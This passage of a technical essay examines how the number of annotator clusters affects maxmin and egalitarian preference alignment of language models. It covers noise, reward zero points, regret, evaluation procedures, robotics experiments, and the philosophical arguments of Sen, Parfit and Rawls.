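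They then sampled 4,000 users from the 200 personas, with repeats, and gave each user five comparisons. Using the hard-assignment algorithm from *MaxMin-RLHF*, they clustered the users with K set to 1, 2, 3 and 5, and averaged the resulting cluster rewards. They judged accuracy by how closely this average matched the true mean utility of the population. K = 2 was more accurate than the pooled reward, but accuracy fell at K = 3 and K = 5.

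Aouad and colleagues suggest that splitting the sample may have made each cluster's reward noisier, or that the algorithm may have converged to a poor solution. The first explanation is easy to believe because, with 20,000 comparisons, the pooled reward has about seven comparisons per parameter, while each of five equal clusters has only 1.4 per parameter.

Five comparisons are also too few to sort people into clusters reliably. The personas' choice probabilities differed by 10 percentage points on average. If two clusters chose a given kind of response 45% and 55% of the time, the best possible rule would put a user with five comparisons in the right cluster only 59% of the time.

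There may be a third explanation. The paper's formula weights each cluster by its number of users, but its pseudocode takes a plain average of the cluster rewards. If the experiment used the plain average, small clusters would have had too much influence, and this could have hurt accuracy more at higher K.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about the egalitarian objective, because its target was mean utility and it trained no maxmin policy. Extra clusters would probably harm a maxmin policy more, because errors in different clusters partly cancel in an average, while a minimum tends to select a cluster whose utility is underestimated.

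Clustering may not be worth doing if the goal is to estimate mean utility. Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator, which uses a single reward function and no annotator identities, outperformed clustering at every value of K. It replaces the usual loss with one that counts only whether the reward ranks each pair as the annotator did, not by how much. If people's deviations from mean utility are symmetric, the response that most people choose also has the higher mean utility, so this simpler target is enough. In their main comparison, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true mean utility from about 63° to 41°. However, a developer can't use it to find out which group is worst off.

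### How much data more groups require

Theoretical results agree that more groups need more data, but they differ on how much. In Park and colleagues' bound for cluster-specific policies, the term for noise is proportional to

$$\frac{dK \log(m/d)}{m}$$

where *m* is the number of comparisons from each person and *d* is the number of features in a representation that all the rewards share. Doubling K therefore requires somewhat more than twice as many comparisons per person to keep this term the same. The number of annotators does not appear in it, so recruiting more people would not help. The full bound takes the fourth root of this term plus others, a slow rate that Park and colleagues attribute mainly to having to allow for every possible assignment of people to clusters. It is also an upper limit on a sum over all users, so it doesn't directly describe the worst-off cluster.

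Research on group distributionally robust optimization is closer to the maxmin objective. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, give a method for K groups that comes within a tolerance ε of the best possible result using a number of samples of order

$$\frac{K \log K}{\varepsilon^2}$$

They describe this rate as nearly the best achievable. Going from 10 groups to 100 multiplies it by 20, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 4.

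Some problems are easier than this worst case. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) points out that the proof of the lower limit relies on groups whose losses are almost equal. If every model leaves a few groups clearly worse off than the rest, the number of those groups can replace K in the main term. Identifying them still requires samples from all K groups, but this adds only a smaller term. The result helps developers little if they raise K by splitting similar people, because the new clusters will have nearly equal losses.

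Small groups add a further cost. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a policy directly on the group whose preferences it currently fits worst. After *T* training steps, their bound on the error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_{\min}} \cdot \frac{a + b\,K \ln K}{T}}$$

where *n* is the total number of comparisons, *n*_min is the number from the smallest group, and *a* and *b* are constants. If the groups are equal and the part with K dominates, going from two groups to ten requires about 83 times as many steps for the same guarantee. A group that supplies 2% of the data multiplies the required steps by 50 compared with K = 1, before counting the effect of K itself.

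This bound concerns only how well training fits the comparisons that developers already have, not how well those comparisons represent the groups. Ramesh and colleagues ran simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, using several ways of training a policy. In one variant, the worst-case version of identity preference optimization had a lower worst-group loss on validation data than the ordinary version, but a larger worst-case error in true reward. They attribute this to overfitting. A worst-case version of DPO did better than all the other methods in that test, so the problem is not inevitable.

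All three papers on robust optimization assume that developers know the groups, and they measure every group's loss on the same scale. Rewards learned from comparisons may not share a scale across groups.

### Every cluster needs its own zero

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If *r_k*(*x*, *y*) fits cluster *k*'s choices, then so does

$$r_k'(x,y) = r_k(x,y) + f_k(x)$$

for any function *f_k* of the prompt. With one cluster this is harmless, because adding the same number to every response's reward doesn't change which response is best. With several clusters, each can have a different *f_k*, and adding 10 to one cluster's rewards can make a badly served cluster look well off. Every extra cluster therefore needs a zero point for each prompt, which no number of comparisons can supply.

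The choice of zero matters a lot in the ten-annotator example. The table gives the lowest cluster reward for each answer with K = 3 under four choices of zero, all of which fit the annotators' comparisons equally well.

| Zero point for each cluster | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The common scale assumed so far | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | C |
| Its worst answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
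| The average of the three answers | −2.5 | −1.83 | −2.33 | B |
| Its best answer | −5 | −4 | −5.5 | B |

The lone annotator gets a utility of 4.5 from C but 1 from B, so the choice of zero point can matter as much to that person as the choice of K. The formula in *MaxMin-RLHF* compares the learned rewards directly, with whatever zero points training happened to give them.

Chidambaram and colleagues consider setting each user's worst response to zero and give an example of what can still go wrong. Two users have these rewards for three responses:

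| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| User 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The lowest reward is 0 for response 1, 0.01 for response 2 and 0.02 for response 3, so the maxmin rule chooses response 3. Compared with response 2, this raises user 1's reward by 0.01 and lowers user 2's by 9. User 1 has the lowest reward because they barely care which response they get, not because the policy treats them badly.

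A careless annotator can look just like user 1. Given enough comparisons, the reward function learned from someone who answers at random becomes almost flat, and every response scores close to zero. Under this choice of zero, the maxmin objective would prioritize the people whose answers contain the least information.

The worst response is also a poor reference point for a language model, which can produce an unlimited number of bad responses. If developers use the worst one in their dataset, the zero point of a cluster's scale depends on which responses they happened to collect.

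### Minimizing the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the zero-point problem by minimizing the largest regret, measured against the policy trained for each cluster alone, π*_k*:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_k \; \big[R_k(\pi_k) - R_k(\pi)\big]$$

Here *R_k* is cluster *k*'s expected reward. If developers add the same number to all of a cluster's rewards for a prompt, that number appears in both terms and cancels, so regret doesn't depend on where the reward scale's zero is. In the two-user example, the largest regret is 10 for response 1, 0.01 for response 2 and 9 for response 3. The regret rule therefore picks response 2, which is plainly the better choice.

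Their method, MinMax-DPO, never calculates the rewards. The soft-assignment algorithm described earlier, which they call EM-DPO, first trains a policy for each cluster. In DPO, a policy implies a reward, up to an unknown term for each prompt:

$$r_k(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The unknown term cancels in the regret, so developers can sample responses from both policies to estimate how much cluster 1 would lose under cluster 2's policy. They then look for the mixture of the K policies with the lowest maximum regret. This search is a two-player game in which one player chooses the mixture weights and the other chooses the cluster with the largest regret.

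In the three-group simulation mentioned earlier, the intended shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, and each group strongly preferred a different one of three responses. Standard DPO served only the largest group. MinMax-DPO gave the three policies nearly equal weights, so each group had the same regret. A group's favorite response was worth 15 units on average and the others about zero. With perfect versions of both policies, switching from standard DPO to MinMax-DPO would therefore lower the largest regret from 15 to 10 and raise the average regret from 6 to 10.

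This simulation can't show that regret is better than a normalized maxmin reward. All three groups had the same gap between their best and worst responses, so maximizing the lowest reward would also give the three policies equal weights if each group's worst response were set to zero. The two rules differ only when this gap is larger for some groups than for others.

#### Regret still depends on the cluster count

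The policy still depends on K when regret replaces reward. In the ten-annotator example, the two rules choose different answers, but both choices change as K rises.

| Clustering | Maxmin reward chooses | Minmax regret chooses | Largest cluster regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | A | A | 0 |
| K = 2 (7, 3) | B | A | 2.67 |
| K = 3 (7, 2, 1) | C | B | 4 |
| K = 10 | C | B | 4 |

The best policy also changes with K when policies can answer at random, as MinMax-DPO's mixtures do. With K = 2, the best mixture gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. With K = 3, it gives A 44% of the time, B 49% and C 7%.

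The refinement result has a mirror image here. Suppose developers split a cluster *C* with *n* members into parts *D_j* with *n_j* members. The best policy for the whole cluster can't give its members a higher average than they would get if each part had its own best policy. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Regret}_C(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\, \mathrm{Regret}_{D_j}(\pi) \;\le\; \max_j \mathrm{Regret}_{D_j}(\pi)$$

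Splitting clusters can raise the largest regret but never lower it. With K = 1, the lowest possible regret is always zero, so choosing K to minimize regret would always select K = 1 or a value tied with it.

Regret doesn't solve the problem of noise either. It is the gap between the reward a cluster gets from the policy and the best reward it could have had, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose an annotator is indifferent among ten responses and each estimated reward has an independent standard error of 2. The response with the highest estimate will appear about 3.1 units better than a typical one, so the annotator will seem to have a regret of 3.1 when the true regret is zero. Averaging over a cluster of 100 such people reduces the false regret to about 0.31.

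Comparing regrets across clusters still requires a common unit, though not a common zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, the unit depends on how consistently people choose. If someone's reward gap is 2 but they answer at random a fifth of the time, their choices imply a gap of only 1.4. The regret rule would then treat their loss as smaller than the identical loss of a more careful annotator. Dividing each cluster's rewards by their range would give every cluster the same maximum regret, but it would also inflate the preferences of people who are nearly indifferent, along with any noise in them.

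### Partial remedies

Developers can reduce the noise without lowering K by pooling data across clusters. In Park and colleagues' model, everyone's comparisons help to train one representation, a small set of features on which people's preferences differ. Each cluster needs only its own weights on those features. If the representation reduces 4,096 features to 10, each extra cluster adds 10 reward parameters instead of 4,096. In the earlier AIC example, the smallest share of annotators that a new cluster needs would fall from more than 100% to 0.55%.

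This works best for differences that many people share. Park and colleagues' guarantee assumes that annotators' weights are spread fairly evenly over all the features. If only a few people care about some quality of a response, the shared representation may leave it out, and then no choice of K could recover their preference. They also prove that the error for an individual can't in general shrink faster than √(*d*/*m*), so a shared representation doesn't remove the need for long records.

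Shrinkage pulls each cluster's estimate toward the average for everybody, and pulls harder when the cluster has less data. The standard formula is

$$\tilde U_k = w_k \hat U_k + (1 - w_k)\,\hat U_{\text{all}}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_k}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of true utilities across clusters. If τ is 1 and σ is 2, a cluster of 100 keeps 96% of its distance from the average, a cluster of 10 keeps 71%, and a single annotator keeps 20%. Developers can do something similar with whole reward functions by adding a penalty for distance from the pooled reward.

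Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it pulls unusual people's scores toward the average as if they were probably errors. An annotator who is truly 3 units below the average would appear only 0.6 below it. When all clusters are the same size, shrinkage also doesn't help developers identify who is worst off, because it moves every estimate toward the average by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. It is mainly useful for comparing policies, because it reduces the penalty on those that developers have measured less precisely.

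A softer rule than the minimum would also help. Park and colleagues analyze a family of rules with a parameter α, which can be applied to annotators' utilities:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha u_i}\Big)$$

As α approaches zero, this becomes the average, and as α goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. In the example with 1,000 equal annotators, setting α to −1 would put the result about 2 units below the truth, compared with 6.5 for the minimum. Developers would then have to justify their choice of α as well as K.

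The most direct remedy is a minimum cluster size. With a minimum of 50 members, 1,000 annotators can form at most 20 clusters, and the lowest estimate in the equal-utility example would be about 0.5 below the true value. It makes more sense to set the minimum in comparisons than in people, because one person who made many comparisons can provide as much information as several who made few.

Any minimum cluster size also excludes somebody. If the ten-annotator example required at least two people in each cluster, the lone annotator would have to join either the pair or the majority. Either way, the maxmin policy would give answer B, and the lone annotator would get a utility of 1.

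## Choosing the count by what the trained policy does for annotators

Developers can choose the number of clusters, K, by training a policy for each candidate value, measuring how well each policy serves individual annotators, and keeping the K whose policy does best. This downstream criterion differs from held-out likelihood, information criteria and silhouette scores, which measure how well a clustering describes annotators' preferences.

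The extra work can be worthwhile because a reward model that predicts labels well doesn't always train a good policy. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six existing reward models on pairs in which only one response met a particular user's needs. They then trained a small language model with each reward model and had a larger model judge how well its responses met those needs. The reward model with the lowest accuracy, 54%, produced the second-best policy, while one with 66% accuracy produced the worst.

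### Why the yardstick must stay the same for every K

A trained policy's lowest cluster utility can't be used as the score for choosing K, even though training maximizes it. By the refinement result, this score would select K = 1 or a value tied with K = 1. The score also measures different things at different values of K. In the ten-annotator example, it is an average over ten people at K = 1 but can be a single person's utility at K = 3.

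A valid comparison needs a yardstick *W* that depends only on individual utilities and not on the clusters used in training. If π_K is the policy trained with K clusters, developers choose

$$\hat K = \arg\max_K \; W\big(u_1(\pi_K), \dots, u_N(\pi_K)\big)$$

*W* could be the mean, the minimum or a tail average, which is the mean utility of a fixed worst-off share *q* of individuals. To calculate a tail average, developers sort the utilities from lowest to highest and average the first *qN* of them:

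$$T_q(\pi) = \frac{1}{qN} \sum_{i=1}^{qN} u_{(i)}(\pi)$$

For the ten-annotator example, these yardsticks give the following scores.

| K | Answer | Mean | Average of the worst-off 30% | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | **7.7** | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 5.7 | 4.33 | 1 |
| 3 | C | 4.5 | **4.5** | **4.5** |

The mean is highest at K = 1, while the tail average (the average of the worst-off 30%) and the minimum are highest at K = 3. Moving from K = 1 to K = 2 raises the tail average by 2 units but lowers the minimum by 1, because the pair gain and the lone annotator loses.

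The best K also depends on the size of the tail. For the worst-off 40%, the averages are 4.25, 4.75 and 4.5, so K = 2 scores highest. For the worst-off half, they are 5.4, 5 and 4.5, so K = 1 scores highest. Choosing the measure is therefore an ethical choice. Developers who choose a 40% tail have decided that gains for the pair can make up for a loss to the lone annotator, who ends up worst off.

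If the rewards and the training were perfect, developers wouldn't need an experiment to choose K by the mean or the minimum, because the policy for K = 1 would maximize the mean by construction and the policy for K = N would maximize the minimum. For the same reason, scoring every policy by the two-cluster grouping would select K = 2.

The experiment is useful because real rewards contain errors. With 1,000 annotators, the rewards for K = N could be so noisy that the worst-off person does better under the policy for K = 10 than under the policy for K = N. Once developers have chosen the minimum as their goal, they can compare the trained policies to see how many clusters their data support.

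Keeping the groups fixed makes scores comparable but doesn't show how individuals fare. *APPA* (2026), which trains language models on the preferences of several groups, reports the lowest average score of any group in a fixed set. This is a fair way to compare training methods, though it would miss someone like the lone annotator, who gets 1 from answer B in a cluster that averages 5.

### A procedure for comparing the policies

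To avoid judging a policy by the same errors that shaped it, developers need people and prompts that they did not use in training. A sound procedure looks like this:

1. Choose the yardstick, including the size of the tail, before training any policy.
2. Divide both the annotators and the prompts into a training set and a test set.
3. For each K, cluster the training annotators, fit the cluster rewards and train a policy. Repeat this with several random seeds, and give every K the same training budget and drift penalty.
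4. Ask each test annotator to rate every policy's responses to the same test prompts, without revealing which policy wrote which response.
5. Average each person's ratings of each policy, then calculate the mean, the tail average and the minimum across people.
6. Resample the test annotators many times, keeping each person's ratings together, to get a confidence interval for the difference between any two policies.
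7. Choose K by the yardstick from step 1, then test the winning policy on fresh annotators, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Step 4 uses ratings because comparisons don't show how much better a response is. But one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Annotators could instead compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed reference model, and the policy's win rate with each person would be that person's score. This puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 100%, but it treats slight and strong preferences alike.

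New annotators should rate the policy's responses if it will serve a wider population. If it will serve only the original annotators, such as the staff of one company, they should rate its responses to new prompts. As with held-out likelihood, a small group of new annotators may include nobody with a rare preference.

#### Uncertainty in the tail

The tail average is harder to measure than the mean. With 200 test annotators, the worst-off 30% is 60 people. If the difference between two policies has a standard deviation of 1 across annotators, its standard error is about 0.07 for the mean and 0.13 for the tail. The minimum depends on one person's ratings, so developers should report it but should rarely use it alone to choose K.

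Noise makes the tail look worse than it is, as it does for the minimum. Suppose 100 annotators all get the same utility and each measurement has a standard error of 1. The lowest 30 measurements will average about 1.2 below the true utility. To correct for this, developers can split each person's ratings in half, use one half to identify the worst-off 30%, and average those people's scores from the other half. This removes the bias in this example. In general, though, the split estimate makes the tail look better than it is, because the noisy first half will miss some people who really are badly off. Averaged over repeated tests, the two estimates therefore bracket the true tail average.

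#### A worked example with coffee

Brodkey and colleagues followed much of this procedure in a study of group welfare that used people's ratings of four coffees. They set aside about 10% of the raters to help choose six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They kept these groups fixed, trained on one simulated comparison from each remaining person, and measured welfare with ratings from held-out people. They repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times and widened their confidence intervals to allow for the overlap between training sets.

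They measured the largest distortion in any group, where 1 means the group did as well as under the single rule that suits it best. A method that learned one rule from everybody's comparisons had a worst-group distortion of 1.28. Their method, which can serve groups differently, had 1.08, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.15 to 0.25.

Choosing among the four coffees at random gave 1.12, better than the rule learned from everybody. The learned rule raised average utility compared with random choice but lowered it for several groups, which the mean alone would not show. The study did not vary the number of groups. Its measure averages over everyone in a group, so it cannot show what happened to the worst-off individuals.

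### An experiment with several cluster counts

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared several values of K by individual welfare. They simulated 30 users and four walking or running robots. Each user gave weights adding up to 1 to three features of a robot's movement, such as energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait. Users labeled a short clip "good" if its weighted score was above 0.5 and "bad" otherwise. Each user labeled 50 clips for two of the robots (Hopper and Walker2d) and 100 for the other two (HalfCheetah and Ant). In some runs, added noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

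The PREC method clusters users with a version of expectation-maximization. Each user's labels count fully toward their own cluster's reward. They also count toward every other cluster's reward with a weight of 0.05, which keeps small clusters from overfitting. PREC then trains a separate policy for each cluster. The developer sets the number of clusters, K, and the experiment used values of 2, 3 and 5.

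For every K, Kim and colleagues calculated each user's true score for the movement that the user's assigned policy produced. They reported the mean across all users, the mean across the worst-off 30% (nine users), and the Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the utilities and is zero if any user's utility is zero.

Without label noise, K = 3 and K = 5 beat all the alternatives, including one pooled policy and one policy per user, on all three measures for all four robots. K = 2 usually did nearly as well, and most of these advantages remained with label noise. The paper plots the welfare results for each K but tabulates only the average over the three values, which appears below with the silhouette scores.

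| Robot | Mean | Worst-off 30% | Nash | Silhouette, K = 2 | Silhouette, K = 3 | Silhouette, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.785 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.427 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.572 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.652 | 0.451 | 0.634 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

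The average silhouette is highest at K = 2, whereas the welfare results were best with three or five clusters. A developer who chose K by silhouette would probably have picked too few clusters for these users. The comparison is loose because the silhouettes come from a separate experiment with several mixes of users. Kim and colleagues also calculated them from the users' true weights, which a real developer wouldn't know.

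Without label sharing between clusters, the average for the worst-off 30% fell for every robot, with the largest drop for Walker2d, from 0.481 to 0.364. This supports the idea that small clusters need other people's data. The same comparison includes a variant for Ant with a Nash welfare of 0.421 and a mean of 0.413. Nash welfare is a geometric mean, which can't exceed the ordinary mean, so at least one of these figures is wrong, and small differences in these results deserve some caution.

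#### The best count depends on the number of labels

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels from each Hopper user between 10 and 500. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC generally did much better than both the pooled policy and separate policies for each user. With 500 labels, separate policies had the highest mean and Nash welfare. This is expected, since noise in small clusters' rewards matters less when there are more labels.

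More surprisingly, with few labels the pooled policy had the highest or nearly the highest average for the worst-off 30%, but this average fell sharply as the number of labels rose from 100 to 500. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to increasingly diverse and conflicting feedback. A developer with little data who cared only about the worst-off 30% might have done best with K = 1, the setting that people usually associate with neglecting minorities.

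#### Separate policies are a different problem

Each PREC cluster gets its own policy, so the experiment doesn't test a single maxmin policy, and people in different clusters don't have to compromise. With perfect rewards, a separate policy for every user would give everyone their best possible result and do best on all three measures. Only noise and the resources needed to maintain many policies favor a smaller K.

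In the ten-annotator example, giving each cluster its own favorite answer would raise the mean from 7.7 at K = 1 to 8.5 at K = 2 and 8.85 at K = 3. Under a single maxmin policy, the mean would fall from 7.7 to 5.7 and then 4.5. The lone annotator gets 1 at K = 2 in both cases. PREC's results are therefore weak evidence about which K to use for a single policy, although they are good evidence that clustering can improve learning from sparse data.

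### Measuring the worst-served user directly

Another robotics experiment measured the lowest satisfaction among individual users. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, gave every simulated user a separate reward model, as in K = N, and trained each one until it predicted at least 90% of held-out preferences correctly. They then scored each user's satisfaction with the resulting policy from 0 to 1. The table shows results without label noise for 100 users who wanted a robot to run at different speeds.

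| Method | Mean satisfaction | Worst-served user |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on each user's reward | 0.352 | 0.001 |
| Inverse preference learning, without a separate reward model | 0.299 | 0.075 |
| CurriPO, Kim and Choi's method | 0.512 | 0.235 |

Every reward model was accurate, but standard training still left at least one user with almost no satisfaction. This happened because some users wanted behavior that training rarely discovered from the starting policy. For the fastest target speed, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even when training increased from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps. Held-out accuracy would not have revealed this failure. Mean satisfaction would not have either, since standard training had a higher mean than inverse preference learning but a lower minimum.

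CurriPO trains on users' rewards one after another and saves each resulting policy. For a user who wants an unusual behavior, it starts training from a saved policy that already comes fairly close. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest. CurriPO had the best result for the worst-served user in 15 of 16 combinations of task, population size and label noise.

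Kim and Choi's results also show why minimums from groups of different sizes are hard to compare. On the running-speed task, increasing the number of users from 12 to 100 barely changed CurriPO's mean satisfaction (0.514 and 0.512), but its minimum fell from 0.348 to 0.235. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is hard to serve, so developers should test every K on the same people. Kim and Choi did not vary K, and CurriPO, like PREC, can give different users different policies. Their finding is still relevant to a single maxmin policy, because raising K to protect a small group achieves little if training can't find the responses the group wants.

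### Collecting labels where they help most

If two values of K perform too similarly to choose between them, developers can collect more data. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats data collection as a sequential design problem, in which developers use the results so far to decide which comparisons to request next and which annotators to ask.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, developed a method that includes people's welfare in this decision. An AI model first predicts every person's preferences from a written profile, and developers can replace some of these predictions with human labels. A person's utility is a measure of how accurately the labels represent their preferences. The approximate value of requesting a label from person *i* is

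$$\text{estimated error of the prediction} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

where *w_i* is any extra priority that developers give the person, *U_i* is the person's current utility, and ε is a small constant. If ρ is 1, current utility makes no difference, while lower values favor people whom the labels represent badly. With their settings of ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, correcting the same error counts about twice as much for someone with a utility of 0.75 as for someone with 0.90.

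Experiments with simulated people used true labels for 20% of comparisons. On one dataset, the average utility of the worst-off 10% was 77.1% with no true labels, 81.8% when the comparisons to label were chosen at random, and 87.5% when the paper's method chose them. When policies were trained on the labels, the method recovered 75–86% of the gap in average predictive accuracy between training on AI labels alone and training entirely on true labels. The gains extended to people who had supplied no training data.

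Most of the improvement seems to come from finding the AI model's errors rather than from favoring the worst-off. The 87.5% figure comes from a version with equal weights and ρ = 1. Lowering ρ to −5 without adding other priorities raised the average for the worst-off 10% by less than 0.3 percentage points. Ding and colleagues also tried changing the welfare settings for the trained policies on two datasets, which moved each result by at most 0.13 points. The gains over random selection were at least 0.37 points.

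The main limitation is that Ding and colleagues' utility measures how well a model predicts someone's preferences, not how well its responses serve that person. They prove that their method maximizes estimated label quality, weighted by welfare, for a given budget, but this doesn't guarantee the best policy. In a small follow-up, 13 people ranked responses by how well they suited the simulated profiles. The method averaged a rank of 2.30 out of 4, compared with 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for training on all the true labels.

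*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives a formula that is closer to policy welfare, though only for a pooled reward. The effect of collecting more of one person's answers to a question is the gap between that person's choice probability and the pooled model's prediction, multiplied by how much welfare depends on the question. If an annotator chooses a response 90% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the gap is 0.3. If the model already predicts 90%, extra answers have no effect on average. The formula needs a welfare weight for every person, so developers again have to decide whose welfare matters most before using it.

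The same reasoning applies to the ratings that developers use to choose K. If the policies for K = 2 and K = 3 give equivalent responses to 90% of prompts, ratings on those prompts can't distinguish the policies. Spending the whole budget on the other 10% gives ten times as many useful ratings as spreading it evenly across all prompts. Developers should then score the 90% as ties when they calculate each person's utility, or they will exaggerate the difference between the policies.

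### Cheaper substitutes for training every policy

Training uses the most computation. Testing K from 1 to 6 with three random seeds takes 18 training runs, and five-fold cross-validation raises this to 90. Reusing policies can save a lot of time. With 100 users, CurriPO took 1.6 hours to train, while the methods that trained for each user separately took 22 to 48 hours. But the starting point can affect the outcome. When Kim and Choi shuffled the order in which CurriPO trained on users' rewards, satisfaction at the fastest target speed fell from 0.445 to 0.128. So if developers start the K = 3 run from the finished K = 2 policy, K = 3 could look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the clusters.

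Developers can save work by reranking, also called best-of-N sampling. They generate, say, 16 responses to each prompt from the original model. For each K, they score these responses with the cluster rewards and keep the best one. They can use the same 16 responses for every K, and test annotators need to rate a response only once even if it is kept for several values of K.

Reranking has to match the maxmin objective, which averages each cluster's reward over all prompts before taking the minimum. Suppose one prompt has a response worth 10 to cluster 1 and 0 to cluster 2, another prompt has the reverse, and both also have a compromise response worth 4 to each cluster. Choosing the response with the highest minimum for each prompt selects both compromises, so each cluster averages 4. The two uneven responses score higher on the maxmin objective because they give each cluster an average of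 5. To match this objective, developers can rank responses by a weighted sum of cluster rewards, using the same weights for every prompt, and raise the weight of whichever cluster has the lowest average reward until the minimum stops improving.

Ma and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that reranking can substitute for training. Reranking 16 responses put their six reward models in the same order as full training did, except that the fourth and fifth changed places. But average scores varied much more after training, from 0.08 to 0.33, than after reranking, from 0.18 to 0.23. The original model averaged 0.14. Reranking improved on it with all six rewards, but training made it worse with two. The training had no drift penalty, which may have contributed to these failures.

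Other research suggests that reranking results may not predict results after training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted how well a reward model worked for reranking, but results after training also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for reranking, yet can train a worse policy than a less accurate one. This is possible because reranking uses only the order of the rewards, while training also depends on how much they differ among the policy's responses. A small cluster whose reward model ranks responses accurately but scores them almost equally could therefore do well in reranking and still gain little from training.

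Reranking also can't select a response that the original model never generates, which could hide the benefit of a separate cluster for people with unusual preferences. It is best suited to ruling out values of K that do clearly worse on the chosen measure, so that developers can train policies for only the two or three that remain. If the aim is to protect a small group, at least one of these should be a larger K, even if it did no better in reranking.

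## Whose welfare the minimum should be taken over

Developers who choose K by a tail average evaluate each policy by how individuals fare, but the maxmin objective used to train those policies is defined over clusters. Choosing K therefore settles two separate questions at once: whether the objective should also be defined over individuals, and how much priority it should give to whoever is worst off.

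### The argument for individuals

The case for fine clusters has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Egalitarians care how well off each person is, not how well off groups are on average.
2. A cluster can have a high mean utility while one of its members is badly off.
3. The minimum should therefore be over individuals, with K = N or as close to it as the data allow.

The first premise has wide support among philosophers. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) describes the rule that judges a state of affairs by the utility of its worst-off person. Leximin, a stricter version, breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off people, then the third, and so on. Both versions compare persons. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's view that distributive principles apply to "individual persons, individual human lives".

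Sen also gives an example of why the average is not enough. Two people share some income, and one of them, who is disabled, gets half as much utility from any amount of it as the other does. A utilitarian would give the disabled person less income because the other person turns it into utility more efficiently. The disabled person would then have less income and also get less utility from any amount of it. A policy trained on mean utility similarly tends to favor the annotators whose utility is easiest to raise. Sen argues that the worst-off rule has serious limitations too, and doesn't recommend it as the remedy.

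The ten-annotator example establishes the second premise, because answer B serves the three-person cluster well on average but does not serve the lone annotator well.

Chakraborty and colleagues cite an egalitarian rule about individuals but apply it to clusters without arguing for the change. Their stated aim is a single model that honors diverse preferences without bias toward particular groups. That aim could justify a minimum over groups, but the rule they cite doesn't.

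Setting K = N doesn't remove all averaging, because each annotator's utility is still an average over prompts. Someone who gets excellent help with recipes and terrible help with a medical problem can have a high average. Parfit distinguishes giving priority to people who are worse off in their lives as a whole, people who are worse off at the time, and people with more urgent needs. A minimum over annotators' average utilities is closest to the first, and an egalitarian could reasonably prefer one of the others.

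### What one annotator can decide

In the ten-annotator example, going from K = 1 to K = N changes the answer from A to C and lowers mean utility from 7.7 to 4.5. The seven majority members lose 5.5 units each, or 38.5 in total. The pair gain 2.5 each and the lone annotator gains 1.5, for a total of 6.5.

The lone annotator determines this outcome. Without that person, the maxmin policy for the other nine would give answer B, with a minimum of 6. Including the lone annotator changes the answer to C, so that person gains 3.5 units and the other nine lose 15.5. The result would be the same with seven million people in the majority, because the minimum does not depend on how many people lose.

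Egalitarians deny that the mean is what matters, so a lower mean is not a decisive objection by itself. The stronger objection is that the minimum gives the worst-off person absolute priority, which neither premise supports. Parfit describes an alternative, the Priority View, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh a small one to the worst-off. Someone who holds this view can accept both premises, judge policies by individual utilities, and still choose A.

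The argument for K = N therefore needs a third premise, that no gain to anyone else can justify a loss to the worst-off person. This premise is much more controversial than the other two. It is also risky in practice, because estimates of individual utilities are unreliable, so the person whose estimated utility determines the policy may only appear to be worst off.

### Rawls's representative positions

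In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defends the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. He applies it from the point of view of a few representative social positions rather than person by person.

Rawls's main reason is that there are too many possible positions. Besides farmers, there are dairy farmers, wheat farmers, farmers with a lot of land, and so on indefinitely. Rawls says that "the assessment of so many competing claims is impossible", so a theory of justice has to treat some positions as more basic than others.

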